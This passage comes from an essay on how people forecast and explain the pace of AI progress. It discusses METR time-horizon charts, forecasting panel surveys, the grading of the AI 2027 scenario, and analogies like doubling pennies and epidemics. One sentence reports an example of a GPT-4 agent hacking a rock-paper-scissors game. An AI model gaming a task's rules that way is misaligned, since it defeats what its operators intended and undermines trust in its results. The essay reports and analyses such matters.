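| Median forecast for the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Doubling time this implies | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Eight hours, if that doubling time continued | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Eight hours, if growth continued in a straight line | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Median forecast for eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

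On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two forecasts. By October, the Epoch index implied a horizon of almost nine hours, judging by the figures Naam uses to criticize such extrapolations. This value was converted from the index, not measured directly. If it is roughly right, the panel's forecasts for December were too low by a factor of two or three, and AI passed the eight-hour mark in 2026.

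For the rest of 2026, the experts expected a doubling time of about seven months, which is close to METR's long-run trend. Their forecast was still exponential, but it used the slower historical rate rather than the faster recent one. At the recent rate, with a doubling time of 131 days, a time horizon of 1.5 hours in April would have grown to almost six hours by the end of December.

They may have had a reason for choosing the slower rate. A commenter in the forum discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* noted that at the end of 2025, the 80% horizon stayed between 27 and 32 minutes over several releases while the 50% horizon jumped. Anyone who relied on the 80% figures would have seen a plateau just before a steep rise.

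For eight hours, the superforecasters gave the date a straight line would give. The experts and the public gave later dates, so adding instead of multiplying can't fully explain their answers. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or may not have compared their two answers. These are group medians, so they may not describe any one person's reasoning. Unlike in Meikle's second study, the public expected slower progress than the experts, with a median date seven years later.

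On average, panelists have since come to expect a larger impact from AI. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale where 8 corresponds to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. While 15% raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered it by more than a point.

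### A forecast that was too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that ran ahead of events. It described AI systems taking over programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measured progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this preliminary figure to about 75% in July. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule.

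At 65% of the predicted pace, developments that take 12 months in the scenario would take about 18. The scenario's final year begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. Dividing both figures by 0.65 moves that year to a period from late 2027 to mid-2029, the range Lifland and Kokotajlo give before they allow for other changes. At 75%, the period would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

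The percentage depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures, which also make their forecast look less accurate. By all of these averages, progress was slower than the scenario predicted, but the scenario predicted such rapid change that 65% of its pace was still very fast.

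The same group then erred in the opposite direction. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that AI programming had improved faster over the previous few months than the group had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

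Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger revision in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. This doesn't contradict the earlier grades, since AI can be behind schedule on test scores but ahead in its effect on research. However, the calculation is based on one company and an uncertain estimate. METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold.

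The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and METR's staff probably misjudged how much AI would help with research. They work with exponential trends all the time, so it's hard to believe that they went wrong because they couldn't imagine compound growth.

### Unwelcome conclusions

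Meikle suspected that people also reject conclusions because they dislike them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In his fourth study, 802 participants first chose how intelligent computers were compared with humans or chimpanzees, and then how fast computers were improving. They then saw what their answers implied after 50 years and rated how far they agreed with it. For example, someone who thought humans were a thousand times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, saw that computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

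On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.29 in the human group and 4.54 in the chimpanzee group. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. The method is clever because the survey did the arithmetic, so people could disagree only with the consequences of their own assumptions. But all four averages are above 4, the middle of the scale, so "reject" overstates what the typical participant did.

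The two groups also judged different claims. The claim that computers will surpass chimpanzees is less unpleasant to hear, but it is also easier to believe. Participants chose their own starting points, so the groups may have seen quite different numbers. Some people may also have seen an absurdly large result and decided that their assumed growth rate couldn't last for 50 years, which would be a sensible correction rather than wishful thinking.

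The fifth study gave 639 people one of three versions of four predictions. One prediction was that by 2060 machines would be capable of most tasks that humans can do today. The neutral version added nothing to this, the pleasant one added that people would be free to pursue their passions, and the unpleasant one added mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral version, 4.15 for the pleasant one and 3.66 for the unpleasant one. The unpleasant endings lowered agreement, but the pleasant ones didn't raise it. Some of the unpleasant endings were also bolder claims. For example, it is easier to believe that people will sleep in self-driving cars than that governments will forbid them to drive.

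In the sixth study, 909 people read that machines would help with or replace a growing number of American jobs. Those who read about help and prosperity agreed more than those who read about replacement and poverty (4.09 against 3.48). Meikle also varied how fast the number grew, so that machines would reach essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055. Agreement fell from 3.99 for the slowest growth to 3.63 for the fastest. However, people should find the later date easier to accept, because anything that happens by 2055 has also happened by 4516. The fastest case also contains an error, because at 50% growth a year, 50,000 jobs would become all 125 million by about 2038, not 2055.

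This study was the only one designed to test whether motivated reasoning makes exponential growth bias worse. If it did, the gap between the pleasant and unpleasant versions should have widened with faster growth. Meikle found no significant interaction (p = 0.28) and suggests that a larger sample might have shown one. A small interaction is still possible, but the data don't support one.

He also cites a Gallup poll in which most Americans thought AI would eliminate jobs but not their own. Most of them could be right, even though this looks like wishful thinking. If AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs, four out of five workers would keep theirs.

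In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, groups that were more positive about AI also expected faster progress. About 70% of superforecasters, 58% of experts and 42% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States, and they expected AI to reach the eight-hour horizon in 2028, 2030 and 2037 respectively. Motivated reasoning would produce this order, but so would differences in knowledge. Motivated reasoning also explains individual commentators' forecasts poorly. For example, thezvi expects very fast progress and thinks it would probably kill everyone. Fear can also make people pay closer attention to a trend.

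### What exactly was the question?

Some apparent errors about AI come from vague questions. Meikle's main evidence that machines could identify cancer in 2016 was a television report on IBM's Watson, which had named the same treatments as doctors in 99% of 1,000 cases. A participant who knew about Watson could still have answered "2030" if she was thinking of a machine that diagnoses patients in an ordinary hospital.

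Changes in definition can also make forecasts appear to shift. The experts in Meikle's comparison gave a median of about 2045 for machines that do most jobs as well as a typical human. In 2026, the institute's experts gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence. The later date does not necessarily mean that experts became more pessimistic after a decade of progress, because the newer definition requires a system to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The 2050 date also applies only if most panelists eventually agree that such a system exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance.

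Critics have found problems in the institute's other questions too. One survey offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* objects that respondents could not choose "none of these". A forecaster who expected less progress than the slow scenario had to pick it anyway, which would make her look more optimistic than she was. The institute also revised its report after readers found an error in how it presented predictions about other people's judgments, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

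Even a careful forecaster can have trouble grading her own predictions. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that she had expected AI not to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI-proved theorems that summer, she at first thought her prediction had failed, but when she looked more closely, the result was less clear than she had assumed.

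The forecast date for an automated programmer depends on how long a time horizon the job is assumed to require. When Kokotajlo revised his forecast in April, he lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at his estimated doubling time of four months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

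The longest time horizon METR reports depends partly on which models it tests, so forecasters have to predict METR's testing as well as AI progress. METR says that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, it had no published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### Uneven abilities and slow adoption

Two people who use AI for different work can hold very different views of it and both be right. Time horizons differ enormously between kinds of task, and METR found that AI agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do. A programmer who sees AI finish a day's work and a manager who finds its research proposals useless could each accuse the other of misreading the trend.

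The November update by Kinniment and colleagues found that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that systems remained weaker at judgment than at programming, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that AI fell short on open-ended tasks. A forecast of slow progress on such tasks would so far have been more accurate than one that applied the programming trend to everything.

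Adoption adds another delay. While writing his dissertation, Meikle asked the AI researcher Stuart Russell when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said probably not until 2025 or 2030. The median answer in a pilot survey of 100 people was 2055, which Meikle presents as a sign that the public will be surprised. People still drove nearly all those miles in 2026, so 2025 was much too early and 2030 looks unlikely. The public may have allowed more time for regulation and for replacing existing cars, or may have guessed well by luck.

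Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which describes METR's study. The company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. The productivity estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may overrate help that makes work feel easier. If it is accurate, most of the gain in individual productivity doesn't carry over to the models. Anyone who judged the pace of AI progress by how fast their own work was going would greatly overestimate it.

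### Which benchmarks people forecast

The record also depends on which questions people choose to ask. Forecasting projects prefer benchmarks that are new, prominent and still difficult. AI companies like to improve their results on prominent tests, so those scores may rise faster than general ability. The first scores are low by design, which leaves a lot of room to rise. Forecasters who treat such a benchmark as a random sample of AI's abilities will tend to guess too low, even if they understand exponential growth.

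Naam adds that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can score, and AI has improved fastest on those. The panel's underestimates of AI's performance on certain tests therefore don't show that the same forecasters underestimate its effect on the economy.

Surprising results also attract more attention than accurate forecasts. Among 172 questions, a few outcomes given a 2% chance might well happen even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated, so the Olympiad result alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The errors on the three other benchmarks make bad luck a less likely explanation. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades are more useful here because they scored a whole set of predictions they had made in advance.

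Some of the panel's other forecasts will show whether the underestimates extend beyond benchmarks. The median expert expects the capacity of the world's very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. The median expert also expects people with at most a year of experience to remain about 7% of new employees at leading technology companies until 2040.

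## Published explanations of how fast AI improves

Most people learn how fast AI improves from articles, not from METR's data or a forecasting panel's report. The articles compare AI progress to a doubling penny or an epidemic, print a single chart, or show an old system's answer next to a new one's. These devices can make fast growth much easier to grasp, but many explanations only briefly address the separate question of whether AI actually grows that way.

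### Pennies, grains and lily pads

In the best-known doubling story, the inventor of chess asks a king for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The first half of the board takes about 4.3 billion grains, which a king could supply. The whole board takes 2^64 − 1 grains, or about 18 quintillion. The last square holds one grain more than the other 63 combined. Probably the most useful lesson of the story is that the latest step in any doubling series adds more than all the earlier steps combined.

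In the University of Kansas release, Meikle asks whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times. The penny would become about 184 quadrillion dollars. The release mistakenly gives 184 billion, which would take only about 44 doublings. You can estimate the answer without a calculator. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, or roughly a thousand, so sixty multiply it by roughly 10^18, and the remaining four multiply it by 16. That makes roughly 16 quintillion pennies, or 160 quadrillion dollars. The estimate is low because it rounds 1,024 down to a thousand.

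An anonymous web page, *The most important thing to understand about AI right now*, illustrates AI progress with a penny that doubles every day for 30 days. It is worth $5.12 on day 10, $5,242 on day 20 and $5.37 million on day 30. The arithmetic is right, but AI doesn't double every day. The 29 doublings from day 1 to day 30 would take nearly ten years at one doubling every four months, or about 17 years at one every seven months.

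METR's measurements of task length run from two seconds for GPT-2 to about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, or some 16 doublings. After 16 doublings, on day 17, the penny is worth $655. Its largest gains come later, and they correspond to growth that nobody has yet observed in AI. Thirteen more doublings would take the penny to day 30 and turn a working week into about 160 working years.

In the lily-pond puzzle, the pads double every day and cover the pond on day 30. They cover half of it on day 29, though day 15 is a tempting answer. The puzzle is a good way to explain why a threshold can seem to arrive suddenly. However, it ends just when the pads run out of room, and real pads would get in each other's way before then. If their growth followed an S-curve, they would cover half the pond on one day, two-thirds on the next and 80% on the day after. The pond also has a known size, whereas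 nobody knows the equivalent limit for AI.

All three stories use a doubling time, the frame that helped Schonger and Sele's students most, so they are a reasonable way to introduce the arithmetic. What readers learn may not last, though, since experiments on teaching people about compound growth have had mixed results. The stories are also not evidence about AI, because the storyteller decides that the penny doubles, while any doubling in AI has to be measured. The only support Meikle gives in the release is a remark that AI has progressed exponentially "in tandem with computing speed", but chess computers also got exponentially faster, and their ratings rose in a straight line.

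### An epidemic as a model for AI

In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025), Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared doubts about AI to reactions to COVID-19 in its early weeks. He complained that people see AI make mistakes when programming or designing websites and conclude that it will never match humans at this work, although a few years earlier it couldn't do the work at all. He thought it would be extremely surprising if a trend that had lasted for years suddenly stopped.

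The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* makes the same comparison and credits it to the philosopher Will MacAskill. According to the post, journalists in early 2020 cautioned that the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. But if 300 cases double every three days, they pass a million in about five weeks, so the small number was a poor reason for calm. The comparison is good for correcting one particular mistake, judging a growing quantity by its present size.

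The comparison with an epidemic is weaker as an argument that AI will keep growing. An epidemic grows exponentially because each infected person can infect others. A longer time horizon doesn't cause further lengthening in this way, except to the extent that AI does AI research. Epidemiologists also know that epidemics end when people become immune or avoid one another. The post concedes that the case for continued growth is less robust for AI than it was for COVID-19. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* makes a similar objection using bacteria, which grow exponentially only until they reach the edge of the dish. After that, their growth levels off or, in the worst case, the population collapses.

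COVID-19 is also an example of the opposite mistake, overestimating growth. In Fansher and colleagues' data, projecting the growth rate of late March 2020 forward nine days gives more than twice the actual number of American cases. Someone who had learned only that people underestimate exponential growth would have had no reason to expect the slowdown.

The blog post also shows how much estimates of growth depend on the doubling time. It says the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, then rounds this to two doublings a year and arrives at millionfold growth in a decade. Doubling every seven months would give about 145,000-fold growth.

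The post also claims that progress would still be explosive if the trends slowed by a factor of five. This is fair for the number of AI systems that companies can run, which the post says grows 25-fold each year, because a fifth of that pace is still almost a doubling every year. But the task length would double only every 35 months and grow about elevenfold in ten years.

### The public career of METR's chart

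METR's chart of time horizons has had more influence than any story about pennies or viruses. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article from April 2026, suggests it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. The article calls the chart a "Rorschach test", meaning that people see in it what is already on their minds. Optimists saw human-level AI approaching, people worried about safety saw a catastrophe, and some chief executives changed their strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments.

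METR's researchers also drew different conclusions from it. The reporter asked them how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, would start in 2026. Their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

MIT Technology Review called METR's chart of AI progress "the most misunderstood graph in AI" in February. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) later quoted METR's Sydney Von Arx, who had told the magazine that people were reading too much into the chart. Thompson explains that a measure which becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision". The first myth he corrects is that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs.

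Several published descriptions get the unit wrong. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reports that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of the tasks AI can complete doubles in that time, while success on tasks of any given length rises much less. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* correctly explains that a one-hour task is one that takes a person an hour, but then sums up METR's question as how long the model can keep working on its own, which METR doesn't plot. The Star describes tasks that AI completes "reliably", although a system fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon.

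The numbers also changed as people passed them on:

- Zero Shot Press starts the trend at two minutes in 2019, when METR had two seconds. Growth from two minutes to 12 hours in seven years implies a doubling time of ten months. Starting from two seconds, it is about six.
- Newsroom America and Faisal both write that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The 2025 chart showed seven. A reader who compares four months with the latest figure of 3.6 will think that the pace has hardly changed.
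- The Star compares the chart to Moore's Law, by which the number of components on a chip doubles every year, and adds that the law held for more than 50 years. Moore himself changed the doubling time to two years in 1975. Over 50 years, the difference between the two rates is a factor of 33 million.

On 17 March, Thompson was still giving METR's February figure for Claude Opus 4.6, more than 14 hours, although METR had lowered it to about 12 hours two weeks earlier. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At METR's doubling time of 131 days, growth from 5 hours to 66 takes 16 months.

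Philip Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, written for policymakers, is better than most. Fox defines the unit, warns that the latest values are noisy and tells readers to watch the slope of the curve instead of the current point. This is good advice because the slope changed much less than the individual horizons when ErnestScribbler varied the human task times. But the slope depends on the starting year. Fox uses a doubling time of seven months for his projections, while noting that the doubling time since 2024 seems to be about three and a half months.

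His projections also show how easily a unit can confuse people. He starts from a horizon of 12 hours and expects AI to do week-long tasks in 2028, month-long ones in 2029 and year-long ones in 2031. With a doubling time of seven months and a 40-hour week, the dates should be 2027, 2028 and 2030. His dates fit if he counted all 168 hours of a week, or if he started from METR's long-run trend line, which was at about four hours by then. He doesn't explain which he meant. If the report about GPT-6 Astra is right, AI could already do week-long tasks by September 2026, before any of these dates.

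Experiments give mixed support for explaining AI progress with one chart. A logarithmic axis suits steady exponential growth because people extend straight lines well, but many misread the values on it. In research by Fansher and colleagues, people who saw a graph were less accurate than people who saw a table, but usually more confident. A famous chart may therefore make people more confident about a trend without helping them forecast it.

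The chart also doesn't measure how useful AI is. The Star reports a randomized trial in which METR found that programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In early 2026, when the time horizon was doubling every few months, METR estimated that the real effect had probably become a speed-up of about 20%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that a "sheen of rigor" has helped flawed research persuade even experts. Its complaints about unrealistic tasks and a small, biased group of human testers weaken the trend less than they weaken a headline figure such as "12 hours", which is what most people remember.

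### Setting old systems beside new ones

AI Digest's *How fast is AI improving?* (2023) is an interactive page where readers can compare how older and newer language models answer the same question. In the opening example, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 get the answer wrong and GPT-4 gets it right. Readers can see the change without interpreting units or axes. AI Digest aims to ground its account of AI trends in such examples.

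A single question can make steady progress look like a jump. Three wrong answers look equally bad even if the third was nearly right. The reader also can't tell whether GPT-4 would pass most such questions or only this one. AI Digest reduces these problems by showing scores on whole benchmarks and letting readers pick the subject, although from a list it chose.

The choice of models also affects how fast growth appears. The page gives training costs of about $4,600 for GPT-2 in 2019 and $50 million for GPT-4 in 2023, an increase of about tenfold a year. It puts average growth in spending on the most capable systems since 2009 at threefold a year. GPT-2 was probably cheap for its time, so starting with it makes the rise look steeper than the general trend.

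AI Digest also describes a forecasting tournament that Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley organized in 2021. Contestants predicted that AI would score 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems in 2022 and 21% in 2023. The actual scores were about 50% and 70%. AI Digest uses these results to illustrate abilities that emerge suddenly, but they are better evidence that forecasters were surprised, because a score can rise steadily and still surprise people who expected slower progress.

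Further down the page, AI Digest shows a GPT-4 agent hacking a rock-paper-scissors game and acknowledges picking a successful example because such agents were unreliable. Few explanations are this open about selecting successes. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* discusses METR's study of Anthropic. RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of its successors. The article tries to make "twice as fast" feel real. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo. By late 2025, it could work for more than 30 hours and build an app. A year later, AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years.

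The first step took two years and the second took one, which is meant to show that the pace of progress doubled. Chatbots, apps and mathematical proofs have no common scale, so a reader can't tell whether the two steps were equally large. Each example is also among the most impressive of its time. The 30 hours are the AI's working time, which is a different quantity from METR's horizon. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, a horizon of about five hours.

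The same article contrasts an AI that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry" two years ago with one that found thousands of security flaws this year. This compares a notorious failure with a triumph, and comparing a triumph from 2024 with a failure from 2026 would just as easily make AI look stagnant. 80,000 Hours does give METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up, and the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that an unusually large training run may explain part of it. Ord puts the speed-up at about 1.4 times. Unfortunately, these doubts appear long after the vivid examples.

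Honest articles about AI can leave readers with very different ideas of it, depending on which tasks they cover. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, instead of the usual showpieces. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index.

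A fair before-and-after comparison needs tasks chosen before anyone sees the results. It should give the old and new systems' success rates on the same kind of task and include failures as well as successes.

### A short explanation of current progress

The following explanation tries to avoid these problems:

The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by the length of software task they can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person who is new to the project. In autumn 2026, the best systems could do tasks of about a working week, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that. The length has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. It would reach about eight weeks by September 2027 at that pace, or three to four weeks at the slower average pace since 2019. METR's tasks are well defined and a computer can check them; AI does much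 less well at ordinary work. At OpenAI, agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. If the best systems still can't do two-week tasks by September 2027, on tests that include enough long tasks, progress has probably slowed sharply.

Some of these choices rest on experiments and others only on judgement:

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| A doubling time instead of a percentage | Experiment: doubling times reduced underestimation among Schonger and Sele's students |
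| The result of each pace after a year | Experiment: the same students were bad at comparing two growth rates |
| Numbers instead of a graph | Experiments, but with small and inconsistent differences |
| A definition of the unit | Judgement, based on published misreadings |
| A dated example that includes failures | Judgement |
| A range and a slower pace | Judgement, with some support from the overestimates of April 2020 |
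| A test for a slowdown | Judgement |

Four months is a rounded figure. METR's estimate since 2023 is 131 days, and the November figure that Faisal cites is about 110 days. The estimate since 2024 is 89 days, but it rests on fewer systems. The "working week" is the least certain number. The range of half to twice is also rough, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was much wider.

The projection stops after a year because the effect of an error in the doubling time grows quickly. The faster pace gives a result just over twice as high as the slower one after one year, and it would be about ten times as high after three.

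The OpenAI example covers thousands of ordinary working hours instead of a single success, and its two dates are close enough for readers to remember both. However, the company is reporting on its own products, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October. The example also looks inconsistent with the first paragraph, since a system that can do week-long tasks half the time should do better than 46% on tasks of a few hours. The inconsistency is deliberate, because results on METR's tests do differ from results in daily work, and a reader who sees both numbers is less likely to assume that the horizon describes how the system would perform as an employee.

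The slowdown test uses a threshold of two weeks, which corresponds to one doubling in a year. The faster pace would bring three doublings in that time, and the slower pace almost two. A stricter threshold would make it harder to tell a slowdown from measurement error. The test refers to the best systems because a single disappointing system wouldn't be enough to show a slowdown.

The explanation leaves out METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. A short text has no room to explain this caveat properly, and "twice as fast" would sound much too certain without it.

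### Persuasion and understanding

Some people who explain AI progress also want readers to act on it, and a vivid explanation may persuade readers without helping them understand. The Foundation for American Innovation compares people who play down AI's impact to "tsunami optimists" who ignore the official forecasts and expect to ride out the wave in a high-rise. The comparison assumes that the wave is coming, and is apt if it is. The Foundation also attributes repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness", which makes any doubt look like a symptom of that blindness, even a doubt based on a real limit.

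Sceptics also simplify. Ge and colleagues put the heading *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* at the top of the pages of their S-curve preprint (2026), and most readers will remember it rather than the concession in the text that it is "not clear that progress will plateau".

One way to judge an explanation is to ask whether it would have to change if AI progress stopped, because readers can learn about AI only from the parts that depend on what AI does. The penny story and the tsunami would stay the same. METR's chart would flatten, if the tests were hard enough, and so would OpenAI's success rates.

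Vivid examples are still useful. A commenter under *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* recalls believing the graphs of AI spending in 2022 without really feeling them, and wants to get others to feel them as soon as possible. He has a point, because "doubling every four months" means little to someone who doesn't know what is doubling, and an example can show them. But an example misleads when it replaces the rate of growth, as the chatbot, the app and the proof do in 80,000 Hours' article. Writers should therefore use vivid examples to explain the unit and measurements to support the claim about speed.

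Persuasion and understanding can go together in the experiments. When Lammers and colleagues corrected people's view of an epidemic, those people understood it better and supported distancing more. If people underestimate something dangerous, understanding it better should change their minds. The evidence that graphs alone change attitudes is weak, so the fear that a striking chart will sway readers may be exaggerated. The more serious worry is that an explanation of AI could make readers more confident in their forecasts without making those forecasts more accurate.

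Nobody seems to have tested whether popular explanations of AI progress improve people's forecasts. A researcher could randomly assign people to see the penny story, METR's chart, the short explanation above or nothing. Everyone would then see the early years of two real trends, with the names removed and a few facts about what was driving each, and forecast the rest. Because one trend kept growing and the other levelled off, the test would show whether an explanation taught people to forecast both more accurately or only made them expect more growth, which would raise both forecasts by the same amount.
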